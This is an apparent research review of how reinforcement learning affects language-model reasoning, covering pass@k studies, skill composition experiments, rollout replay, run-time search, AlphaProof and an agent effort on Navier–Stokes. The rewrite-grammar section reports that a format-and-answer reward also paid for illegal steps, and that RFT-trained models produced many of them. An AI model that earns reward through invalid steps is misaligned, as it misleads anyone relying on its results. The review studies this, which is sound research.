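One success in eight attempts doesn't quite show that a problem is "saturated". A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% will occasionally yield a success in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 23%. Most problems that yield a success are easier than that, so the main argument still holds. One would expect ordinary RL to lower pass@256 whether or not the model also learned something new, so the drop alone can't show that it learned nothing.

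RL can also train for pass@k directly, by giving credit to a correct attempt mainly when the other attempts in its group fail. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, improved an earlier method of this kind, raising its average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% with one model and 2.4% with another. Their method also outperformed GRPO. These are gains over other RL methods, and a fair test of the boundary would compare the result with the base model.

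Small differences at large k should be read cautiously, whichever direction they point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, takes the crossing of Qwen3-14B's pass@k curves as proof that RL does not expand what a model can do. The score on the first attempt rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20/30 to 19/30. If the test was a single year's AIME, which has 30 problems, the drop in pass@64 amounts to one problem.

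Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reached the same verdict from curves that didn't cross. They followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, through 13 checkpoints. On GSM8K, the score on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the initial 94.5% as proof that the knowledge was already there. That holds for most of the problems, but the share left unsolved after 256 attempts fell by more than two-fifths, so the range of problems the model could solve widened.

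They also planted mistakes in worked reasoning and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the network's internal activity. The probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance on the reasoning steps. These results support sharpening, at least in this model, but the training had improved the first attempt by only 3.3 points, so there may have been little internal change to find.

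### Longer training and earlier starts

Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct counterexample in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than was usual in academic work and reported tasks that the base model never solved and the trained model always did. The base model might have solved such a task eventually, but a model that fails 1,024 times in a row probably has a success rate below 0.3%, so reaching nearly 100% means improving more than 300-fold.

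But in tests by Wu and colleagues, the same small model became able to solve 48 standard benchmark questions and unable to solve 175 others, so long RL both widened and narrowed what it could do. The type of task probably matters, because a puzzle that a program can generate in endless variations gives RL plenty of practice on a skill that is rare in human text, while standard mathematics problems are common in it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the gains as construction, as in the 30-step example: RL makes sub-tasks reliable enough for the model to complete long chains of reasoning that it practically never completed before.

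The result also depends on the checkpoint where training starts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved intermediate checkpoints, and trained each one in several ways. Their mathematics problems had an average of 23 worked solutions each, but SFT used only one solution per problem in the main experiment. RL used only the final answers.

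After just 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised the first-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, although some repeated runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens didn't improve at all. Direct RL also raised pass@32. In the standard order, SFT raised pass@32 a great deal and the RL that followed lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues concluded that RL expands a model's distribution and that sharpening arises only after SFT. Their explanation is that SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL has little left to discover.

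Other results don't fit a rule that simple. Yue and colleagues found narrowing in mathematics models that had not been through SFT, and the model in *ProRL* had been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before RL expanded its abilities. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the curves in the earlier study had not crossed by that point.

A simpler reading is that whether RL seems to expand or sharpen a model depends on how far the model starts from the level it will reach. From about 10 billion tokens onward, direct RL ended at roughly the same pass@32 as SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. RL raises a weak model to that level, which looks like expansion, but a model that has been through SFT is already there, so RL can only improve its first attempt. With all 23 solutions per problem, SFT alone beat both kinds of RL at 8 and 32 attempts, so training on good examples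 was the better way to extend what the model could solve when there were enough of them.

On the harder MATH problems, where direct RL was less effective, the gain from RL depended more on pretraining data than on model size. The 4-billion-parameter base model did better than the 1-billion-parameter one but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain from RL substantially larger. *Echo Chamber* also found that what RL could achieve depended on the pretraining data.

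Bansal and colleagues got the highest pass@32 by averaging an RL update and an SFT update at every step, but this lowered the score on the first attempt.

### Small runs and the laboratories

The small size of academic runs limits what they can discover. In the seven-billion-parameter experiment that Yue and colleagues ran, each step used 256 problems with eight attempts each, so in 450 steps the model made about 460 attempts at each of its 2,000 training problems. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 had less than a 5% chance of appearing even once, unless its probability rose during training. The run therefore had little chance to reinforce answers that the base model wouldn't also have produced in an evaluation with several hundred attempts. Any expansion of the base model's abilities would have had to come from applying what the model learned on one problem to another. A laboratory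 that made 100,000 attempts per problem would almost certainly find an answer with a one-in-10,000 probability.

Yue and colleagues tried to test larger models and mostly couldn't. OpenAI hasn't released the base model behind o1, and they could run DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model trained with RL alone, at only about 50 tokens a second. At that speed, generating 1,024 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 30 problems, one after another, would take about 71 days. They did compare Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, with the model it started from. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model solved about seven more problems on the 2024 AIME and eight more on the 2025 AIME, but its lead shrank steadily with more attempts. This is the best public evidence that the pattern holds near the frontier, but it covers one model and 60 problems.

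Such tests may become even harder for outsiders to run. In the lecture *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026), who works on open models, warned that complete frontier-scale post-training is quickly moving beyond the means of most groups, as pretraining had by early 2023.

*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) includes a discussion of why RL was working so well. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the conversation by 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, said that people underrate mid-training. By the time RL begins, he said, large amounts of synthetic reasoning data have already taken the model about 80% of the way to its final state, and RL makes fine adjustments from there.

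IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* reports a similar result for Granite-3.3-8B, which scored 16.9% on MATH500 before mid-training, 75.5% after it, and 79.5% after RL. Mid-training produced 94% of the total gain. It also lengthened the average response from 120 tokens to 2,254, so much of what the model learned was to write out its reasoning. Mid-training's share of the gain might be smaller on a harder test, where it would leave RL more room to improve the score.

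Millidge had set out the theory in July, in an essay he labelled speculative, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The essay tries to explain how RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining never could, even though a pass-or-fail reward carries so little information. He argues that all the information in the reward is about the task, while nearly all the information in next-token training is about something other than success. A model that copies a correct solution learns to reproduce its wording, its formatting and every incidental choice, and this noise outweighs the part that made the solution correct.

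RL can be enough when the model needs only a small change. Choosing one of 100 equally likely approaches takes about seven bits of information, which a modest number of rewards can supply. Learning a language from nothing takes vastly more, so RL can't replace pretraining. On this account, the purpose of mid-training is to make the model succeed often enough for rewards to appear and to leave as little as possible for RL to change.

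O'Neill described the result as a sudden transition. On a single task, a model's success rate can jump from 0.5% to 90%, while the average over dozens of tasks looks like smooth progress. A model with a 0.5% success rate has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so even this jump would count as sharpening in a pass@k study. Schulman mentioned a drawback of RL, which is that models trained with it reuse the same themes and character names when they write stories.

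Millidge writes that RL on language models "simply does not (yet) have to explore", because the models have already learned what they need in pretraining and mid-training. When a model never succeeds at some task, developers add better mid-training data instead of waiting for RL to find a solution by chance. This is close to what Yue and colleagues concluded, though Millidge treats it as a reason for RL's success. Mid-training also gives RL an indirect way to extend what models can do, since developers can train one model on reasoning written by an earlier, RL-trained model. DeepSeek did this when it used DeepSeek-R1's solutions to improve the smaller Qwen model. Answers that were rare in the first model can then be common in the second before its own RL begins.

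## How reinforcement learning combines old skills into new ones

A model that learns only from its own attempts can still learn to give answers that the base model almost never gave. One way is composition, in which the model combines skills it already has into a new procedure. In the 30-step example, a simple case, practice on short problems made it possible for the model to solve long ones. In harder cases, the model also has to learn to pass the result of one skill to another.

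### Nested functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a test built from 25 small functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or doubling every character. Their names are meaningless, such as func_16, so a model cannot guess from them what the functions do.

Training had two stages. In the first, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters learned each function separately. The researchers showed the model a function's code, sampled answers and kept the correct ones. They then deleted the code from the prompts and ran next-token training on the remaining text. Training a model this way on its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning (RFT). In the second stage, the model trained with RL on problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), which showed only the functions' names, and received a reward of 1 for the right output. The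 RL problems used one group of functions and the test problems another, so the model had learned every function in a test problem during the first stage but had never practised nesting them.

| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

After RL on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems. Applying two functions in turn at that rate would give about 81% accuracy on pairs, but the model scored under 25%, so it lacked the ability to combine functions. RL on pairs taught it much of this skill, which carried over to deeper nesting than it had trained on. On problems with four nested functions, accuracy rose from about 1% to 15%.

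Accuracy still fell quickly with depth. A score of 64% on pairs corresponds to about 80% per function. At that rate, accuracy on three functions would be 51%, almost twice the actual figure. This may be because several of the functions lengthen the string, which makes later steps harder.

Yuan and colleagues also used a language model to sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Without RL on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, and more than 35% misread its structure. After RL on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting, and the most common error was a mistake in applying a single function.

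The pass@k results partly agree with those of Yue and colleagues. On problems with one or two functions, the model from the first stage caught up with the RL-trained model when given more attempts. But on problems with five nested functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points on the first attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier studies found no new abilities because they tested tasks the base model could already do.

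However, Llama had certainly seen nested function calls in its pretraining data. The first stage trained it on about 116,000 examples that each used a single function, which may have taught it to expect only one. If so, RL was partly undoing a habit that fine-tuning created. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody knows exactly what Llama learned in pretraining.

### Practising the combination itself

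RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them, and other studies found similar results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the skills separately doesn't reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

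Developers can build combined tasks from existing ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two mathematics problems so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. Adding such pairs to RL raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. This shows that practice on pairs helps with longer chains in ordinary mathematics, not only in artificial string puzzles. It doesn't show that RL took the models beyond their support, because they already solved many of the chains.

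Yuan and colleagues also tested whether learning to combine skills in one subject carries over to another. In the game Countdown, players reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. A model fine-tuned on the single string functions and the simplest Countdown problems solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. RL on nested string functions, with no Countdown problems, raised this to 35%, while RL on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model without the basic Countdown training failed completely. So combining seems to be partly a general skill, but the model first needs the basic skills of the new subject.

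### A grammar with known training data

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) generated all the pretraining data themselves to rule out hidden help from pretraining. Their "language" is a set of rules for rewriting strings of 20 letters. Each letter has one to three longer strings it can expand into. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. Each longer string comes from only one letter, so a contraction, which turns a string back into its letter, is never ambiguous.

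They trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of 5 to 50 random legal moves, some of them expansions and others contractions. In the RL task, the researchers picked a letter, expanded it several times, and asked the model to contract the result back to that letter. From ndiq, a solution is

ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

The model has only 256 tokens and has to write out each move in full. A step-by-step solution to a problem of difficulty 1 just fits. Each further level adds one step, so from difficulty 2 upwards there isn't enough room to solve the problem one rule at a time. RL training used difficulties 1 to 3, and the tests went up to 5.

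The harder problems require shortcuts, which can take two legal forms. A macro step collapses several consecutive contractions into one, such as qiq → a. A parallel step performs independent contractions at the same time, such as ndiq → qs. Neither appeared in pretraining. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so a solution that reached the right letter through an illegal step also earned full reward. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could classify every step the model wrote as an ordinary contraction, a macro step, a parallel step or an illegal step.

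The table shows how many problems the pretrained model solved, with 16 problems at each difficulty.

| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The pretrained model failed in all of its roughly 33,000 attempts at the two hardest levels, so its average success rate there was probably below one in 10,000. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The pretrained model also failed on many easy problems that fit the limit, because it had been trained to make random legal moves rather than work towards a single letter. Part of RL's early benefit was therefore probably that it taught the model to work towards the goal.

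At first, RL made the ordinary contractions more reliable. Macro steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered ordinary contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps appeared later and became steadily more common. The model found new macros throughout training, fastest around iteration 10,000, but by the end most of the macros it wrote were shortcuts it had used before.

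Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that the models they trained on Countdown learned types of expressions in a consistent order. The models first learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d). They learned deeply nested ones later, and remained unreliable on those nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

### Why copying successes worked less well

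Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with RFT on the same problems with the same reward. RFT improved faster at first, especially on easy problems, but then levelled off. RL kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

RL did not win by trying more shortcuts. RFT also produced many, but most of them were illegal, while RL produced fewer illegal steps and an increasing share of legal ones. A short calculation suggests why. Take a group of G attempts at the same problem, of which n succeed. Suppose some kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all attempts that contain the step gives

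√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

The sign of the bracket depends only on whether the step is more common among successes than among failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an illegal step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The bracket is 0.5 − 0.75, which is negative, so GRPO makes the step less likely. RFT discards the failures and trains on every token of the 4 successes, including the illegal step in 2 of them.

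Abdulsalam and colleagues point out a limit of this explanation. With unlimited samples, the first updates of RFT and of RL with a pass-or-fail reward would point in the same direction. The difference must therefore come from using small groups (theirs had only four attempts each) and from repeating the process over many rounds, in which the copied mistakes can build up. The calculation also leaves out GRPO's limits on the size of each change.

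*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found a gap between RL and supervised training, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On combinations it had not seen, the model scored 10.5% after SFT on combined examples and 36.9% after SFT on the separate skills followed by RL on combinations.

### What pretraining has to contain

The researchers also changed the pretraining data to see what RL depends on. They varied a weight, ρ, that makes contractions more likely whenever one is possible. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, the contraction has a 25% chance at ρ = 1 and a 57% chance at ρ = 4. A higher ρ makes contractions more common overall and also more likely to follow one another in a chain.

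RL never reliably reached the stage of macro and parallel steps at low ρ, and these steps appeared earlier and more often at higher ρ. To separate the effect of more contractions from that of more consecutive ones, Abdulsalam and colleagues built a dataset with as many contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the one at ρ = 1. So pretraining had to show the rules used one after another as well as teach each rule. If the same holds for language models, text in which people carry an argument through several steps would help later RL more than isolated facts.

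The last experiment trained a real language model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits. A gate combines two true-or-false inputs. For example, A ⊕ B is true when exactly one of A and B is true, so Y ⊕ Y is always false. SFT first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, with gates written as meaningless symbols so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them. RL then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

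After SFT, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that were short enough to solve one gate at a time within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. A solution counted only if every step was valid. Every success on a longer circuit used at least one macro. The table shows how often the model correctly applied each type of macro when it could be used.

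| Macro | Demonstrated in SFT | Required in RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | no | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | no | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed in every problem, so the model couldn't have memorised the macros as fixed strings. The model also used a macro that training had never required, X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X. Like the required macros, this one removes a part in brackets that always has the same value. The model never used the last macro, which needs a different idea.

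*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar limit in a different task, where a Qwen3 model of the same size wrote programs to simulate bouncing objects. After RL on separate skills, such as handling a rotating box or a moving one, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined them, up from almost none. This is a better result than *OMEGA*'s, and it shows that a model can sometimes combine skills without practicing the combination directly. But the model still solved almost none of the problems that involved a qualitatively new kind of motion.

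### When no attempt succeeds

RL can't reinforce a combination that never appears in a successful attempt. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 9 becomes 2. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

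Qu prepared several versions of three small models. Some had learned only F, some had learned both operations separately, and some had also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them. Every version then went through the same RL, which rewarded only solutions with every step correct. Each table entry gives the share of test problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts before RL, followed by its first-attempt score after RL.

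| Training before RL | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 17% | 2% → 23% | 9% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
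| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

All three models carried out F and G almost perfectly after learning them separately. Two of them still gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. But Qu later found in the logs of the third, Gemma, that before RL it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That success rate, about one in 20,000 attempts, was enough for RL to raise the first-attempt score to 48%. Results on the test problems had not revealed this small chance of success, so anyone who wants to predict whether RL will work should measure success on the training problems.

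Qu uses two measurements to describe a model's state before RL: its support, in the working sense, and its primitive coverage, which is the success rate on the weakest of the separate skills that the solution needs, tested one at a time. Together they define three regimes:

- In the amplification regime, both are high, and RL should mostly sharpen the model.
- In the composition-limited regime, the model has the skills but almost never joins them into a solution. RL can expand what the model solves if it finds some successes. Otherwise, the model needs worked examples, easier problems or rewards for partial progress.
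- In the acquisition-limited regime, a skill is missing, so the model needs more supervised training or mid-training before RL is likely to help.

This is a useful way to read the conflicting studies, because Yue and colleagues mostly tested models in the amplification regime, while Yuan and colleagues studied one in the composition-limited regime. But Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what support already does. The test of separate skills also missed a skill that models had. Models that had learned F and then seen 300 combined examples could use G inside a solution but scored near zero when asked to apply G alone.

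Other experiments also suggest that RL needs some successful combinations to start from. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with RL on four nested string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on combined examples first brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half as many training tokens as the RL-only run.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with relabelled numbers. When SFT included problems made of two linked parts, RL extended the skill to three, four and five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. They present this as in tension with the result on nested functions, but the two studies started RL at different depths. Yuan and colleagues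 began with pairs, which the model already solved some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three to five parts and only eight attempts per problem, so their model may hardly ever have succeeded.

The same study shows how much RL can improve a model without teaching it a new method. In some problems the model had to find the result from the starting number, and in others the starting number from the result. SFT taught one model to reason forwards from the starting number, a second to reason backwards from the result, and a third to use either method at random. After RL on harder problems, the forward model scored 58%, the backward model 51% and the mixed model 96%. The mixed model had learned through RL which method suited each type of problem. The other two never learned the method they lacked, and their scores barely changed on the problems it suited.

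### Difficulty at the edge of what a model can do

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how hard the RL problems should be. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems, each needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They ran RL on problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if all the reasoning steps were right.

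On problems of the length seen in pretraining, RL improved success on the first attempt but never success within 128 attempts (pass@128). On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the RL training problems were slightly longer than those in pretraining (11 to 14 operations), a length at which the pretrained model still succeeded occasionally. The gains disappeared when the RL training problems were already familiar or far too hard. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves within many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

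In another experiment, pretraining covered one setting fully, such as animals in a zoo, but included only the simplest two-operation problems in a second setting, such as a school. RL then trained the model on problems with up to 20 operations in both settings. It failed in the second setting when the simple problems were absent from the pretraining data or made up only 0.1% of it. With 1%, it succeeded even on the longest problems. One percent of 10 billion tokens would be about 100 million, far more than a person would need to learn that the same arithmetic applies to a school.

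They also divided a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and RL. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which both stages trained on, spending most of it on mid-training and a little on RL gave the best first-attempt score. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, spending most of it on RL worked better. Combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on these harder problems. This supports the forecast's division of labour in one respect, since supervised training used computing more efficiently to learn what the examples covered, while RL was more useful beyond them.

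Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer raised first-attempt scores on the hardest problems by another 4–5%. This reward relied on a known solution, as did the process reward in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem.

### Whether the gain is in the data or in the loss

RFT uses next-token training and did worse than RL in these experiments, but Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* that next-token training can teach such skills. They ran RL on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 1,000 steps and saved every rollout. Then they went back to the base model and ran next-token training on the saved rollouts, in their original order, with one update per batch. They did not use the rewards or separate right answers from wrong ones.

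The copy followed the original's learning curve almost exactly. Across four benchmarks, its scores differed from the original's by 0.2 to 1.1 points on average. The largest gain came on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. RL raised the first-attempt score from 2% to 70%, and the copy matched it.

This works because each batch of RL rollouts comes from a slightly better model than the one before, so a model that imitates the batches in order improves too. When the copy trained on the batches in reverse order, its MATH500 score rose from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, which used the latest rollouts, then fell back to 57% as it reached the earliest ones.

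Training on the last batch alone was often enough to nearly match the final RL model. Repeated training on its 4,096 rollouts, 0.1% of the total, brought the base model to within one point of the final RL model on three benchmarks. Most of the effort in RL had therefore gone into finding better answers, and learning them took little effort.

Replaying the RL updates themselves on the saved rollouts failed badly, and the first-attempt score on MATH500 fell to almost zero by step 100. For a single prompt, let π be the model that wrote the rollouts, π⁺ the same model restricted to its successful answers, and π̂ the copy. Replaying the RL update pushes the copy to increase

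−KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂).

The first term moves the copy towards successful answers. The second has no effect while the copy and the original are identical, but once they differ slightly, it pushes the copy further away. In normal RL, the model writes fresh rollouts after every update, so this difference never arises. Next-token training on all the rollouts minimises the same KL(π ‖ π̂), which removes the difference.

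The result is consistent with RFT's poor performance on nested functions and the rewrite grammar. In RFT, the model that writes each new batch has learned only by copying its earlier successes, so the data improve less. In the replay experiment, a model that RL had improved wrote the batches. Comparing successes with failures seems to matter most while the model is searching for better answers. Once those answers exist as text, a model can learn them by prediction alone. This supports the participant in Gietelink Oldenziel's thread who questioned the division between prediction and RL.

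Nobody has replayed the rollouts from the experiments on nested functions or the rewrite grammar, where the base model almost never succeeded. The Knights and Knaves puzzles are the closest case, but the base model already solved 27% of them at least once in 32 attempts. Replaying only the last batch was not always enough. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come within one point on GSM8K. On a maze task, one batch gave 16%, compared with 25% for the original, while ten batches nearly matched the original.

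The saved rollouts could also be used to train other models. Sheng and colleagues trained one student on the last batches from two separate RL runs, one on mathematics and one on logic puzzles. It scored 70.8% on MATH500, the same as the mathematics specialist, and 68.3% on the puzzles, compared with 69.7% for the logic specialist. A Qwen3 model about a third of the size did about as well on MATH500 when trained on the larger model's last batch as when trained on new answers from the finished model.

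## Search at run time and the solving of open problems

Developers can also let a trained model search at run time, using more computation on one problem while the weights stay fixed. This yields an answer to that problem only, whereas search during training changes the weights, so its benefit carries over to later problems. AlphaGo Zero used the same tree search to choose moves in matches and to produce training targets.

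With a language model, the simplest method is to draw many independent samples. A single long chain of reasoning can do more with the same number of tokens, because the model can notice a mistake or build on an earlier result. Developers can also run a team of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools, divide up the work and send one another messages. In an evolutionary loop, a program prompts the model to improve the best attempts so far.

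### The checker

All these methods need some way to recognise a good answer. With a perfect checker, pass@k becomes the actual success rate. With an imperfect checker, the gains stop. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. If the search stops at the first accepted answer, that answer is correct with probability

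p / (p + (1 − p)f),

however large the budget.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Checker accepts 0.1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 92% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 1% |

Harder problems require better checkers. Mathematics has an exceptionally good checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer verifies step by step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what they intended to prove.

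Lean also checks partial results. If a long proof splits into lemmas, a system can prove and save each one separately, so the effort adds up over the lemmas instead of multiplying. But the system still has to guess which lemmas are worth proving.

### How search feeds the next model

In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, who had defended search inside a language model against Byrnes, argued on LessWrong that much of the purpose of o1 was to produce training data. Every problem that o1 solves can become a training example for its successor. If o1 reaches the right answer after many dead ends, a developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version. That model then reaches the answer more directly and can use its own search on something harder. AlphaGo Zero's training cycle worked the same way.

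Gwern thought that the gains from run-time search alone soon level off. Computers in the 1960s could easily examine more chess positions than a grandmaster does, but they had not mastered the game because they did not examine the right ones.

In the 30-step example, the returns from search fall quickly because every 10 steps added to a problem multiply the number of attempts the untrained model needs by about 1,000. Training that makes each step more reliable cuts the attempts needed for the 30-step problem from a billion to about 24. Gwern cited Andy Jones's 2021 experiments with the board game Hex, in which a program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

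The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Where a checker can confirm partial results, the gains from search should level off later, because one attempt can build on another's results. Gwern was also guessing from outside how OpenAI used o1, and doubted that the method would work as well in areas with no equivalent of Go's rules. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can certify that a theorem is valid but not that it is worth having. The replay experiment by Sheng and colleagues supports the argument about effort, since finding better answers took most of the effort and a model could then learn them from a tiny share of the rollouts.

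### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, combines the two kinds of search. DeepMind first pretrained a language model on code and mathematics, then used another model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements in Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, using a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's, and trained on the proofs it found. Even a bad translation was useful practice, because it was a precise statement that was true or false.

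For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained with RL at run time. It generated millions of variants of the target problem, such as special cases and easier versions, and trained on them until it could solve the original. This is the same approach as training on 10-step problems before 30-step ones, except that all the practice problems are variants of a single target.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the roughly 600 contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system solved a geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and the computing took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours. The result shows that a model can learn to find proofs that nobody has shown it. Finding these proofs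 didn't go beyond what people can do, since the organisers already had solutions.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind released in May 2025, searches without changing the language model's weights. The model proposes changes to a computer program, and an automatic test scores each new version. The system stores the good ones and puts some of them into later prompts. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 49 for the 4×4 case. The language model improved a program that searches for such methods, and that program found the new one.

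On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. The improvements were small but previously unpublished. Results got worse when DeepMind removed the evolutionary loop and when it used a weaker language model, so both the search and the model contributed.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Its official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one would win the prize. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and in C and D, a flow under a smooth outside force can break down.

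OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how its agents proved C and D. On September 1, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI assigned groups of agents to all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Groups received different versions of each problem, and some received easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup with no outside force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

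OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. The winning group had about 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 13 million each. OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

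People did a good part of what the head of a research team does. They chose the problems, split them into versions, decided which success to build on and moved ideas between groups, but they did not supply the proof.

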